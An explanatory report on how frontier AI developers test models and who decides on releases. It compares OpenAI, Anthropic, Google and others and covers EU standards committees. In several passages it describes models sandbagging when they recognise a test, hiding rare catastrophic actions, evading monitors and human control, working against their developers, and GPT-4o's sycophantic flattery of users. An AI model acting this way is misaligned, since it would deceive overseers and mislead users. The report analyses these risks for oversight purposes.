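OpenAI regards any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's ability because people keep getting more out of the same model with better prompts, tools, or *scaffolding*, the software that lets a model plan and act over many steps. If Alder manages two-hour tasks at release and new scaffolding raises that to three hours the following spring, the original result is out of date, even though the testers made no mistake.

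A developer choosing safeguards needs to know the most that the model could do. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI admitted its tests gave a lower bound but didn't mention a safety buffer. It proposes adding to the test result a conservative estimate of what better methods might achieve. The 1.5 in the table can serve this purpose, but the figure must be larger if the tests are also inaccurate in other ways. OpenAI's May 2026 rulebook says that the company uses safety margins when it decides whether a risk is acceptable, but doesn't say how large they are.

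The problem is smaller when the developer is the most determined user. Google doesn't expect other groups to put significantly more effort into using its models for AI research than it does, so it can judge the risk from this use by how much its own research has sped up, as well as by test scores. It can't judge the risk from criminals this way, because its staff don't use the models to commit crimes.

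Sandbagging is harder to allow for than normal testing error, which has little to do with whether the model would benefit from a low score. A model that recognises a test might hold back because a high score would lead to restrictions, and more capable models may be better at this. If Alder can do eight-hour tasks but stops at 45 minutes whenever it recognises a test, it stays below every alert in the table, and testing more often wouldn't help. The 2025 framework proposes either finding a way of testing that overcomes the sandbagging or using a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored without it.

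Behavioural tests have a similar weakness. The same critic pointed out that a model could take catastrophic actions so rarely that none happen during testing but some happen in use. A clean result is then only weak evidence that the model isn't hiding something.

OpenAI's 2026 rulebook divides this danger into exploratory tiers. A model in the lowest tier can work out that it is being tested if prompted, and may subtly underperform if told to. A model in the middle tier can reliably avoid detection across several kinds of test. In the top tier, monitoring the model and its reasoning can no longer reliably show whether it is escaping human control. A developer can't expect an ordinary test to identify a model in the top tier, because by definition the usual ways of checking no longer work on it.

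By late 2026, developers were paying more attention to whether they could see what a model was doing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes tests of "monitorability", or how reliably a monitor can spot mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that cheats without mentioning it. OpenAI runs these tests during training and before release.

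According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, is placing a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. The team will examine whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, and whether strong tests provoke them into doing so. It will also look for attempts during use inside the company and assess whether OpenAI would detect the reasoning behind them. Evidence from training and everyday use is valuable because it doesn't depend on the model believing a staged scenario, such as a mock hospital. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but not to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable.

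### Safeguards before proof

Since tests can miss abilities, a developer may have to act before it knows that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with the protections required by its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), although it had not established that the model needed them. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that these protections include classifiers that guard against misuse, access controls and security controls.

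OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can use a web browser and carry out tasks for its user. As a precaution, it treated the system as High for biological and chemical risks. In February 2026 it took the same precaution with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, treating it as High for hacking risks.

OpenAI explained in its May 2026 rulebook that it had treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence. Suppose Alder completes enough of the mock hospital tasks that its testers can no longer call it harmless, but they have never seen it carry out a complete attack. The company could release Alder with ordinary protections under a rule that requires proof of danger, but would need the High safeguards under OpenAI's rule.

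How much caution is worthwhile depends on the consequences of being wrong in each direction and on what the company has ready. A precautionary rating is fairly easy to adopt when the classifiers already exist, and much harder when the company would have to stop for six months to build them. An early alert is therefore useful even if it proves false, because it gives the company time to prepare for a cautious decision at the end.

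The decision may have to come quickly. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company concluded from a few days of internal tests and from expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra.

Precautionary ratings make the labels less informative, because "High" can now describe either a model with a demonstrated dangerous ability or one whose developer couldn't rule that ability out. A hospital trying to learn what attackers can do with a model needs to know which applies. Developers could solve most of this problem by publishing the reason with each rating.

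### Why Anthropic found its thresholds ambiguous

Safety frameworks work best when a model is clearly below or clearly above a threshold. Anthropic found that it could be unclear for a long time whether its models had crossed one. The tests it used to show that a model was safe were easier than the real task, so a model could pass them without being able to do the task. Once a model passed, the company could no longer say that the risk was low, but it hadn't shown that the risk was high.

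OpenAI describes the same limitation. Some of its tests can help rule out a dangerous ability when a model fails them, but a model that passes may still lack it. In biology, for example, a model may correctly answer every written question about a laboratory procedure, yet a novice following its advice may still ruin the experiment. Finding out whether the model's advice works in practice takes a laboratory study, and the developer may have a newer model before the results arrive.

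The wording of a threshold can also make it hard to tell whether a model has reached it. Under Anthropic's old policy, a model reached one threshold if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Suppose a model does 90% of such a person's tasks but sometimes chooses a pointless experiment and needs a colleague to stop it. One reviewer might say it obviously hasn't fully automated the job. Another might point out that new researchers also choose pointless experiments and have colleagues to stop them.

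OpenAI's threshold for biology has a similar gap. A model reaches it by giving "meaningful" help to novices who want to create a known threat. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, it isn't clear whether the model has to enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. If 100,000 people with basic training tried, that could mean 10 successful attackers or 100,000.

Anthropic also had a financial incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold. Williams and Freund explain that reaching one under the old policy could require very expensive protections or even a pause. Anthropic gave this incentive as a reason for rewriting the policy in February 2026. An ambiguous threshold makes the incentive more dangerous, because staff can honestly disagree about the evidence and the company can choose the less expensive conclusion without anyone lying.

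The new policy replaces the old threshold for automated research and the one above it with a single threshold. A model reaches it if it can compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Having a specific number to debate is an improvement, but reviewers still have to estimate how fast progress would have been without the model. A team might publish twice as many results because its model is very capable or because the company has bought twice as many chips.

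Anthropic will also publish a Risk Report every three to six months assessing the overall risk. This should make it easier to describe a model that falls in between, since the report can include evidence that points in both directions. Williams and Freund think the reports are valuable but note that Anthropic still largely judges its own work. The company has kept its ASL-3 protections despite the ambiguity.

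### Planning for levels further ahead

Anthropic's old policy specified protections for two levels beyond a model's current abilities. The new one covers only the next level, because Anthropic came to think that planning further ahead was too rigid. Google says it may wait until models beyond the current frontier reach a threshold before choosing their exact safeguards, based on the threats at that time. OpenAI's 2025 framework didn't specify safeguards for Critical models. It required the company to halt further development until it had specified them, and OpenAI expected to update the document before any model got that far. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after Astra came close to the Critical threshold for hacking.

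The companies have a reasonable excuse for not planning in detail two levels ahead, since such a plan would probably describe the wrong attack. But protections take time to build, so the best compromise is probably to start early on those that work against many threats, such as isolated training environments, account monitoring and security for the weights, and to leave the specialised parts until the threat is clearer. For example, Alder's maker can build an account monitoring system before it knows exactly which requests the system should flag.

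OpenAI has since proposed thresholds that don't depend on a list of threats. In early December 2026, its chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman suggested that developers agree on successive levels of general capability and show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each one. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, they want the first threshold to focus on monitorability because models are becoming harder to monitor.

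One proposed measure is *perplexity*, which indicates how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations, so lower is better. A developer can calculate it without imagining a particular attack.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged two serious problems with this measure, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies, and they miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code. Even a perfect measure of general ability wouldn't show whether Alder could break into a hospital, so Alder's maker would still need the story about the gang to decide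 what to build.

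## Who has the last word inside a company when reviewers disagree?

Suppose seven people review Alder before its release. Its hacking score is slightly below the level that requires stronger safeguards, but the testers suspect that better tools would raise it above that level. Five reviewers want another month to attack the account monitor. The chair and one colleague think the monitor is good enough and want to release on time. Under OpenAI's written rule, the chair could recommend release even though most of the group disagrees. The chief executive could then follow the chair, side with the five, or do something else.

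### OpenAI's written rule

OpenAI set up its Safety Advisory Group in December 2023 as part of its first Preparedness Framework, according to the entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in AGORA, a database of AI policies.

An appendix to OpenAI's April 2025 framework gives the final decision to leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. An internal safety advisory group sends leadership a recommendation with its reasons and the risks it sees, and leadership then decides whether to release the model and how much residual risk to accept. Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve for one year, and leadership can reappoint them. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, and OpenAI expects that role to rotate.

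Leadership can also decide without the group. OpenAI wrote that the group can't "filibuster", a term from the US Senate for blocking a decision by refusing to end the debate. If Alder's reviewers kept asking for one more week of tests, the chief executive could approve the release anyway. This prevents a stalemate, but it also means the reviewers can't stop a release by withholding their recommendation.

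The appendix does not require the group to report how its members divided. OpenAI promises to document the group's decision and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. But Alder's chief executive could still receive a recommendation to release without learning that five of the seven reviewers opposed it. A page of written dissent would fix this with almost no effort, and the company could use it a year later to check which reviewers had been right.

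The group has more control over some earlier questions. For example, it makes the final decision when it's unclear whether the framework covers a model. If the chair decides that a small update to Alder isn't covered, the framework doesn't require anyone to write the reports that might have led to a disagreement.

OpenAI also wants the group's requests to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm. This is sensible when only one safeguard is in doubt. If Alder's reviewers distrust only its monitor, for example, they don't need to retest its refusals. But a reviewer who has a general worry and can't yet say which test would settle it will find it harder to make a targeted request.

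In an emergency, the group can fast-track its review of a report, and the chair works with leadership on the immediate response. An employee who thinks OpenAI is breaking its own rules can raise concerns through a separate channel. OpenAI promises to investigate these concerns and take proportionate action on any it substantiates.

### What OpenAI's board can do

OpenAI's board can reverse leadership's decision or order a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee can see how the process works, review decisions, and require reports from management. In September 2024, OpenAI announced that the committee and the full board would have the authority to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. Delaware's attorney general obtained a similar commitment when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The committee can require protections, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's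 own thresholds would permit the release.

These powers are stronger than any the advisory group has, but they are hard to use in time because the 2025 framework doesn't require the chief executive to wait for the committee before releasing a model. If Alder's chief executive approves a release on Friday and the committee meets ten days later, customers may already have had the model for more than a week.

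The board also depends on management to tell it when reviewers disagreed. The committee can demand the underlying reports, but directors have little reason to ask for them if the summary and recommendation they receive show no sign of disagreement.

### Has OpenAI changed the rule since 2025?

OpenAI's May 2026 rulebook does not fully describe how the company governs releases, and refers readers back to the 2025 appendix for the details.

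The May rulebook newly requires OpenAI to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might fail, which would help in a dispute. For Alder, the company might write that the risk is acceptable as long as the monitor catches most attempts to find flaws in hospital software. A reviewer who lost the argument in June could then return in September with evidence that the monitor was missing them.

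The board of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary that provides OpenAI's models in the European Union, also oversees systemic risk for European purposes. OpenAI doesn't explain what happens if that board disagrees with the American leadership about a release.

OpenAI used the 2025 framework to rate Astra on 1 September 2026, although it had announced a rewrite in August. Four weeks later, it was still working on a framework for its new training practices.

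A November 2026 description of OpenAI's process is less definite about the advisory group. OpenAI wrote that safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the group, and that the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The word "may" could be loose drafting, or it could mean that some decisions no longer go through the group. That would be a significant change for a body whose only power over a release is to advise.

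The preparedness team's job was to identify, forecast and measure dangerous abilities, and to supply the advisory group with evidence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, recounts a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. If the team has been disbanded, the advisory group would keep its formal powers, but it might have fewer people to tell it that a favourable test result was misleading.

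### The clause about rivals

OpenAI's framework also allows leadership to lower a safeguard in response to a competitor's actions. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously promised not to release anything above medium risk. Experts were divided over the new policy, and several praised OpenAI for publishing it voluntarily.

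The clause lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements only after it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, and only if the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

There is a decent argument for this, since restricting Alder does less good if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. But a rival's release also gives a chief executive a commercial reason to find that the conditions apply. The phrase "meaningfully increase" is vague enough for honest people to disagree about, and leadership settles the disagreement.

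OpenAI's old limit on releases was cruder. It relied on repeating capability tests on the model with its safeguards in place, a method OpenAI now calls flawed. A model might refuse the test questions and still give the same help to someone with a good jailbreak. The new method examines each safeguard separately, which provides better evidence but requires more judgment.

### Anthropic gives two people the decision

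At Anthropic, an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, in October 2024. Under the May 2025 version of the policy, the chief executive and this officer together decided whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards were sufficient. If they decided to release the model, they first had to share the decision and the underlying report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

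A release is harder to rush when two people must approve it. Suppose the officer thinks Alder needs another month and the chief executive doesn't. The most natural reading of the 2025 rule is that the company can't go ahead until they agree. But the policy didn't include a tie-breaker, and an officer who works for the chief executive may find it hard to hold out for long. A founder in a senior position would probably find it easier than a new hire, though he also has a large stake in the company's success.

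The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of people outside Anthropic's management who elect members of the company's board. Trustees serve one-year terms, and the existing trustees vote on new ones. The trust was designed to gain the power to elect a majority of the directors, but a large enough majority of investors can change the arrangement.

Anthropic (2026) gave the trust three more powers in version 3.2 of the policy, effective from 29 April. The trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve or reject the company's choice of reviewers, and Anthropic must brief it regularly.

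The approval power is probably the most useful of these, because a company that chooses its own critics can choose lenient ones. But the trust can't veto a release directly. If the trustees thought Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model, they could ask for a review, talk to the directors, and eventually elect different ones. Replacing directors takes far longer than launching a model, and the threat of it works mainly if management thinks the trustees would do it.

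Anthropic's recent decisions show how much can depend on who makes the judgement. In February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but conceded that confidently ruling out that it had was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It also published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, so it didn't rely on those assessments alone. When the evidence is this unclear, two careful people could easily reach different conclusions, but readers of the report can at least see why Anthropic reached its own.

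The company also judges whether it has followed its own policy. In 2024 it found that it had completed a round of evaluations three days late, and that some of its tests had lacked basic methods for drawing out a model's abilities. It concluded that the risk was minimal and extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six so that staff wouldn't rush. A three-day delay hardly matters, and rushing makes tests worse, but the people who missed the deadline also decided how serious that was and set the next one.

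Anthropic has since given employees more ways to report a suspected breach, including a route for informal questions. It has also made clear that it can pause development whenever it thinks this is appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require it. This doesn't help a reviewer who can't persuade the company's leaders to pause.

### Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Amazon

Google relies on councils. The February 2025 version of its framework named several, including Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, that could review and approve the response when a model set off an alert. Google could make a model that had reached a critical capability level generally available only after the appropriate governance body found its safety case adequate. Google DeepMind's governance bodies now include a launch review forum and an AGI Futures Council.

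On paper, a Google council has to approve a release before it can go ahead, a power that OpenAI's advisory group lacks. Outsiders can't tell how much difference this makes in practice, because the 2025 framework didn't explain how a divided council would reach a decision or whether a senior executive could overrule it.

The other companies published shorter descriptions in 2025. Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, a leadership team reviews the evidence and can approve a model, ask for more tests or require more protections. Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, executive officers or their delegates decide. Under Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, senior leaders review the safeguards on a model that crosses a threshold. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* assigns particular risks to "risk owners" but does not make clear who decides if a risk owner objects to a launch.

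The table uses these 2025 documents for the last five companies and for Anthropic's two decision-makers.

| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Who can block | What the company publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate | Board and its safety committee | Test results, reasons for release, safeguards on High models |
| Anthropic | Staff and outside reviewers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board; the trust only indirectly | Risk Reports, safety roadmaps, policy changes |
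| Google DeepMind | Safety specialists | Governance councils | A council that rejects the safety case | Framework, model documentation |
| Meta | Research and product staff | Leadership team | No separate body named | Framework, model documentation, research papers |
| Microsoft | Safety and security staff | Executive officers or delegates | No separate body named | Framework, model documentation |
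| xAI | Risk owners | Not clearly specified | Not clearly specified | Framework and updates |
| Amazon | Model and security staff | Senior leaders | No separate body named | Framework, model documentation |

None of these seven companies promises in its framework to follow a vote of its reviewers. Directors and Anthropic's trustees vote, but on much broader questions than whether five engineers are right about a monitor. A company could take an informal vote in the review meeting and follow it every time, but nothing would oblige it to continue if following the vote became expensive.

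Publishing the reasons for a release gives the losing side some indirect influence. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, although it can redact or summarise what it publishes. If Alder's chief executive has to explain in public why the monitor is good enough, he may listen more carefully to the five people who think it isn't. But unless the company also publishes the disagreement, readers can't know which objections he set aside.

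### When Microsoft didn't wait for the safety board

Real disagreements are hard to study because companies rarely describe them. One of the best-documented cases involved Microsoft and OpenAI's joint Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed powerful models before release and was supposed to have more than an advisory role.

*OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (Roose, 2024, New York Times) describes Microsoft's test of a new version of its Bing search engine in India in late 2022. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that the product contained an early version of GPT-4, that Microsoft hadn't obtained the board's approval, and that the board did nothing to stop a wider release after it learned of the test. Microsoft first disputed his account of the test, then confirmed that it had gone ahead without approval.

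OpenAI's directors had trouble finding out what the joint board had approved. *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI* (Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, describes a meeting in the winter of 2022 at which Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that the joint board had approved only one. According to Hagey, a director learned about the test in India from an employee in a hallway, after a long directors' meeting at which Altman hadn't mentioned it.

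If a product team can launch without asking the safety board, it doesn't matter whether the board votes or has a chair with the final say. A company could make its reviewers' approval binding by building it into the release system, so that an engineer can't give customers access to Alder until the approval is on file. Large software companies already do this for changes to important code.

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors used the strongest power they had and dismissed Altman, saying that he hadn't been consistently candid with them. Nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave, and he was back as chief executive within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

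The dispute was about much more than model safety, so it is limited evidence of whether a board can stop a release. It shows that a legal power to remove a chief executive may be hard to use when employees and investors side with him. Delaying one model is a smaller step that a board could probably take without causing a revolt, though a director who remembers 2023 might still hesitate.

### The GPT-4o update

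In April 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to release an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Some testers felt that something was wrong with it, but the automated evaluations looked good. So did the A/B tests, in which a small group of users received the new version and OpenAI compared their responses with those of other users.

Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They couldn't point to a failed test, because OpenAI had no release evaluation for *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI (2025) explained that it had to decide whether to hold back the update based on these impressions alone, and it released the update on 25 April.

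The new version was noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI said it validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it on 28 April and later called the release "the wrong call". One likely cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, since people sometimes give a thumbs-up to flattering answers.

The A/B test was a poor tie-breaker for the same reason. If the danger is that a model pleases people too much, a test of whether it pleases them will favour the dangerous version. The testers had noticed something that the A/B test couldn't measure, but they could have been wrong. Testers who use a model all day often find that a new one feels strange, and a company that delayed every release for this reason would rarely release anything.

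It would have been better to find out what bothered the testers. In a few days, they could have written down twenty conversations that felt wrong, and other staff could have compared the old and new answers without knowing which was which. If most of those staff had preferred the old answers, leadership would have had a result to weigh against the A/B test. Otherwise, leadership could have released the update with more confidence.

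OpenAI changed its process afterwards, promising to treat problems such as deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. This gives testers' concerns more weight without giving every tester a veto. OpenAI didn't name the person who made the decision, and wrote throughout that "we" had made it. Having a single decision-maker is supposed to make clear who is responsible, but that benefit is limited if nobody outside the company knows who that person was.

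### The well-being council and adult content

Another group of advisers had a chance to object to OpenAI's plan for adult content. In October 2025 the company announced an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, made up of specialists in fields such as psychology and mental health. OpenAI said from the start that it would remain responsible for its own decisions. At about the same time, Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults.

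The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that the council had unanimously warned against the plan at a meeting in January. OpenAI had postponed the launch but kept working on the feature. Later in March, the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely.

The council's objections may have made the delay more likely, but there is no good way to tell by how much. OpenAI didn't drop the plan when its advisers objected, and when it later did, it had other reasons too, including concerns among staff and investors. Although the panel was unanimous, it could only try to persuade the company, and it might have had no effect if the feature had been ready in January.

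Adult content is also very different from the hospital attack. OpenAI's severe-harm framework doesn't cover adult content, so the rule about the Safety Advisory Group may never have applied. Many disagreements among staff are probably like this one and the one over the GPT-4o update. They concern products that could hurt people without killing thousands, and companies publish much less about who settles them.

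### Should the chief executive decide?

The most practical argument for giving one person the decision is speed. When OpenAI found that Astra might have Critical hacking abilities, it had to decide within days which work to stop. A committee that needed everyone's agreement might have spent that time arguing over the wording. A chief executive can also move engineers from a product to a safeguard, which an advisory group can't do. OpenAI sensibly makes its leadership responsible for both providing those resources and making the final decision.

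One decision-maker can also be held responsible. If seven people vote to release Alder and the gang attacks the hospitals, each of them can blame the other six. A chief executive who signed a document accepting the residual risk can't easily do that. But the document has to exist and somebody has to be able to punish a bad decision, and a board that never asks to see the document provides very little accountability.

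The argument against giving the chief executive the last word is that they also have to raise money, keep customers and stay ahead of competitors, all of which become harder if Alder is a month late. The harm from the delay is immediate and easy to measure, while the benefit may be an attack that never happens. Even a conscientious chief executive will be tempted to believe the two reviewers who say the monitor is fine.

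OpenAI's leaders have acknowledged the commercial pressure. According to People Matters, Altman and Brockman wrote that the company's September 2026 pause in training and evaluating its most capable models put it at a competitive disadvantage. They want common standards partly so that developers who put safety first don't fall behind. The pause also shows that a company can choose caution despite that pressure. But OpenAI paused after several incidents had become public, when continuing would have hurt it too. Choosing caution would be harder in a private disagreement about an unreleased model.

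California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged in a November 2026 lawsuit that OpenAI's internal culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". According to ITPro, he described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. No court has tested these claims yet. If the state obtains internal records of how OpenAI handled reviewers' objections, those records could be better evidence than anything the companies have published.

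OpenAI's power to appoint the reviewers makes the problem worse. A member of its advisory group who repeatedly argues for delays depends on the same leadership for another term. Even without threatening anyone, leadership could reappoint the colleagues it finds constructive, and after a few years the group would contain fewer people willing to be difficult. A longer fixed term would help, as would letting the board's safety committee choose the chair.

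Outside assessors have less of this problem, but they also have less power. According to thezvi, Apollo Research can publish unfavourable findings about OpenAI's models, but it can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. This makes disagreements harder to hide, but Apollo can't stop a release.

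The terms of access also depend on the company's leaders. In September 2026, Altman pledged to match Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators with the same access as employees. OpenAI signed agreements with evaluators two months later. Thezvi welcomes the agreements and thinks the evaluators are good choices, but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presents them as fulfilling a different commitment, made under a voluntary agreement with the White House. A chief executive's promise is weaker protection than a rule if that executive can later decide what the promise meant.

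The case for letting one person stop a model's release is much stronger than the case for letting one person approve it. If the chief executive stops Alder's release by mistake, the company loses some weeks of sales but can still release the model later, whereas the harm from releasing it by mistake may be impossible to undo. A company could therefore let the chief executive stop a release without anyone else's approval, but require a second signature to release a model over the objection of most reviewers. The second signer should be someone the chief executive can't dismiss, such as the head of the board's safety committee.

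This would delay some safe releases. It would apply only when most reviewers objected, so it would cause little delay overall unless they objected constantly. In that case, the company would have a more serious problem than late releases. Alder's five reviewers would still have to persuade someone that the monitor needed another month, but that person wouldn't also be responsible for meeting the sales target.

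## How do committees that vote or seek consensus decide?

Five of the seven people reviewing Alder want another month, but their company never promised to follow the majority. Many committees outside the developers set out in writing who takes part, how much agreement a decision needs and what the losing side can do next. These committees write test methods, choose which dangers a test covers, or warn a regulator, and some take years.

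### How Europe agrees on an AI standard

A technical standard describes how to make or test something, so that different companies do it the same way. Mueller (2026) notes that standards have become the dominant way of governing digital technologies, from mobile networks to encryption. In the European Union, if a company follows a "harmonised" standard, the authorities presume that the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A harmonised standard is one that the European Commission has requested and then listed in the EU's Official Journal.

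JTC 21, a committee set up in 2021 by the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, writes these standards for the EU's AI Act. It works mainly on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Alder's maker would rely on the code of practice for general-purpose models instead, but a company that built Alder into a hiring tool would need JTC 21's standards.

The committee's members are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR. They send delegates to the committee and nominate experts to the working groups that write the drafts. Organisations representing consumers, trade unions and small businesses can give opinions but can't vote. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half of the committee's participants came from companies or consultancies. One likely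 reason is that drafting a standard takes years of unpaid meetings, and large companies can spare the staff.

The working groups draft by consensus, which the European rules define as general agreement with an "absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. Consensus doesn't have to be unanimous. Suppose nine experts want every developer to hire outside specialists to attack a system before selling it, and a tenth, from a small company, says this would bankrupt her. The chair has to look for a compromise, perhaps a cheaper test for small firms. If the tenth expert still objects and other small companies support her, the group may not have consensus even though the other nine agree. Somebody has to judge whether the opposition is important enough, which gives the chair a lot of influence here too.

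Once the draft is ready, the national bodies vote on it. A public enquiry lasts 12 weeks, during which anyone can send comments through their national body. The committee works through the comments, and the national bodies then have another eight weeks to vote formally on the revised text. Under the weighted rule that CEN and CENELEC have used in recent years, which doesn't count abstentions, a standard passes if at least 55% of the bodies voting are in favour and their countries have at least 65% of the voting countries' population.

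The population test makes large countries hard to outvote. If the bodies of all 27 EU countries voted and only those of Germany, France and Italy were against, 24 of 27 (89%) would be in favour. But those three countries have about 211 million of the EU's 450 million people, so the supporters would represent only 53% of the population and the standard would fail.

A national body that votes against a draft has to give its reasons, and it can appeal to the organisations' technical boards. If it loses, it still has to publish the standard in its own country and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. An EU government or the European Parliament can also object to a harmonised standard, and the Commission then decides what to do.

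The process has been slow. The Commission asked for the AI standards in 2023 and set a deadline of 30 April 2025, which JTC 21 missed. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a standard that passed its enquiry could skip the formal vote. Skipping the vote saves eight weeks, but the national bodies can no longer vote on the text after the committee has changed it.

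The two ballots alone take 20 weeks, nearly three times as long as the median leading model stays in first place. A committee like this can agree on how to document an attack on a safeguard, but a standard list of current jailbreaks would probably be out of date before the first ballot closed.

### The EU panel that can issue alerts

The AI Act also created a scientific panel of independent experts, which can act on a particular model. The Commission selects up to 60 members for their expertise. They must be independent of AI developers, declare their interests publicly and take no instructions.

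The panel can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models. To send one, the panel must have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the Act's stricter rules on systemic risk. The alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons.

Suppose panel members learn that Alder can break into hospital systems, although its maker has reported only modest hacking abilities. If the panel alerts the Commission, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate Alder and, if necessary, restrict the model or order the company to withdraw it. The Commission doesn't have to do any of this, and the Act sets no deadline for it to respond. The Act leaves the alert procedure to separate Commission rules and doesn't specify what outvoted experts can do.

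A mistaken alert does much less harm than a mistaken ban, because an alert only starts an investigation. It would therefore make sense to require less agreement for an alert. If 20 of 60 experts think a model is dangerous, the AI Office should probably hear about it, even though the other 40 disagree.

### Which hazards belong in a benchmark?

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, formed a working group in late 2023 to choose the hazards for its AI safety test, AILuminate. The group's first chairs came from Google, Stanford and Eindhoven University of Technology. Outsiders could join, so developers, academics and civil society groups worked on the list of hazards together.

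The group published a trial version in April 2024 that listed 13 kinds of hazard, but it wrote tests for only seven of them. Version 1.0 followed in December with 12 kinds, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, weapons of mass destruction, suicide and self-harm, hate, privacy and defamation. Elections were on the trial list but not the final one.

AILuminate sends a model 12,000 hidden prompts, about 1,000 for each hazard, and grades it by how many of its answers break the rules. To get the top grade, a model must break the rules in less than 0.1% of its answers, which means fewer than 12 in the whole test. MLCommons published another 12,000 prompts for practice. Keeping the test prompts secret makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass, which matters when developers help to write the test.

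The choice of hazards also determines what a good grade means. Alder could refuse every prompt about hacking and get the top grade, yet still be able to break into a hospital's network, because AILuminate tests how a chatbot answers requests and doesn't have it attack a mock network. To cover the hospital gang, a working group would have to agree on a different kind of test, which would cost far more to run.

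### The body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to create

The three companies are planning a standards body that would be much closer to release decisions than any of these. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea in July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He suggested that the United States set up an organisation like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American brokerage firms. The new organisation's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The industry would provide most of the money, because top engineers and large-scale testing are expensive.

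The body would decide which models count as "frontier" by setting minimum scores on a group of tests. At first, their developers would voluntarily hand over each model up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before anyone could offer it in the US. The rule would apply to foreign and open models too, but it would exempt models below the frontier, such as those from most start-ups and universities.

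A 30-day review of Alder, which is due out on 28 June, would begin on 29 May, two days before the company finishes building its classifier. Thirty days is about as long as the 20 working days that Europe's code treats as appropriate. Hassabis also wants to update the tests regularly, perhaps every quarter at first. A developer that releases a new model every seven weeks would then face new tests at roughly every second release.

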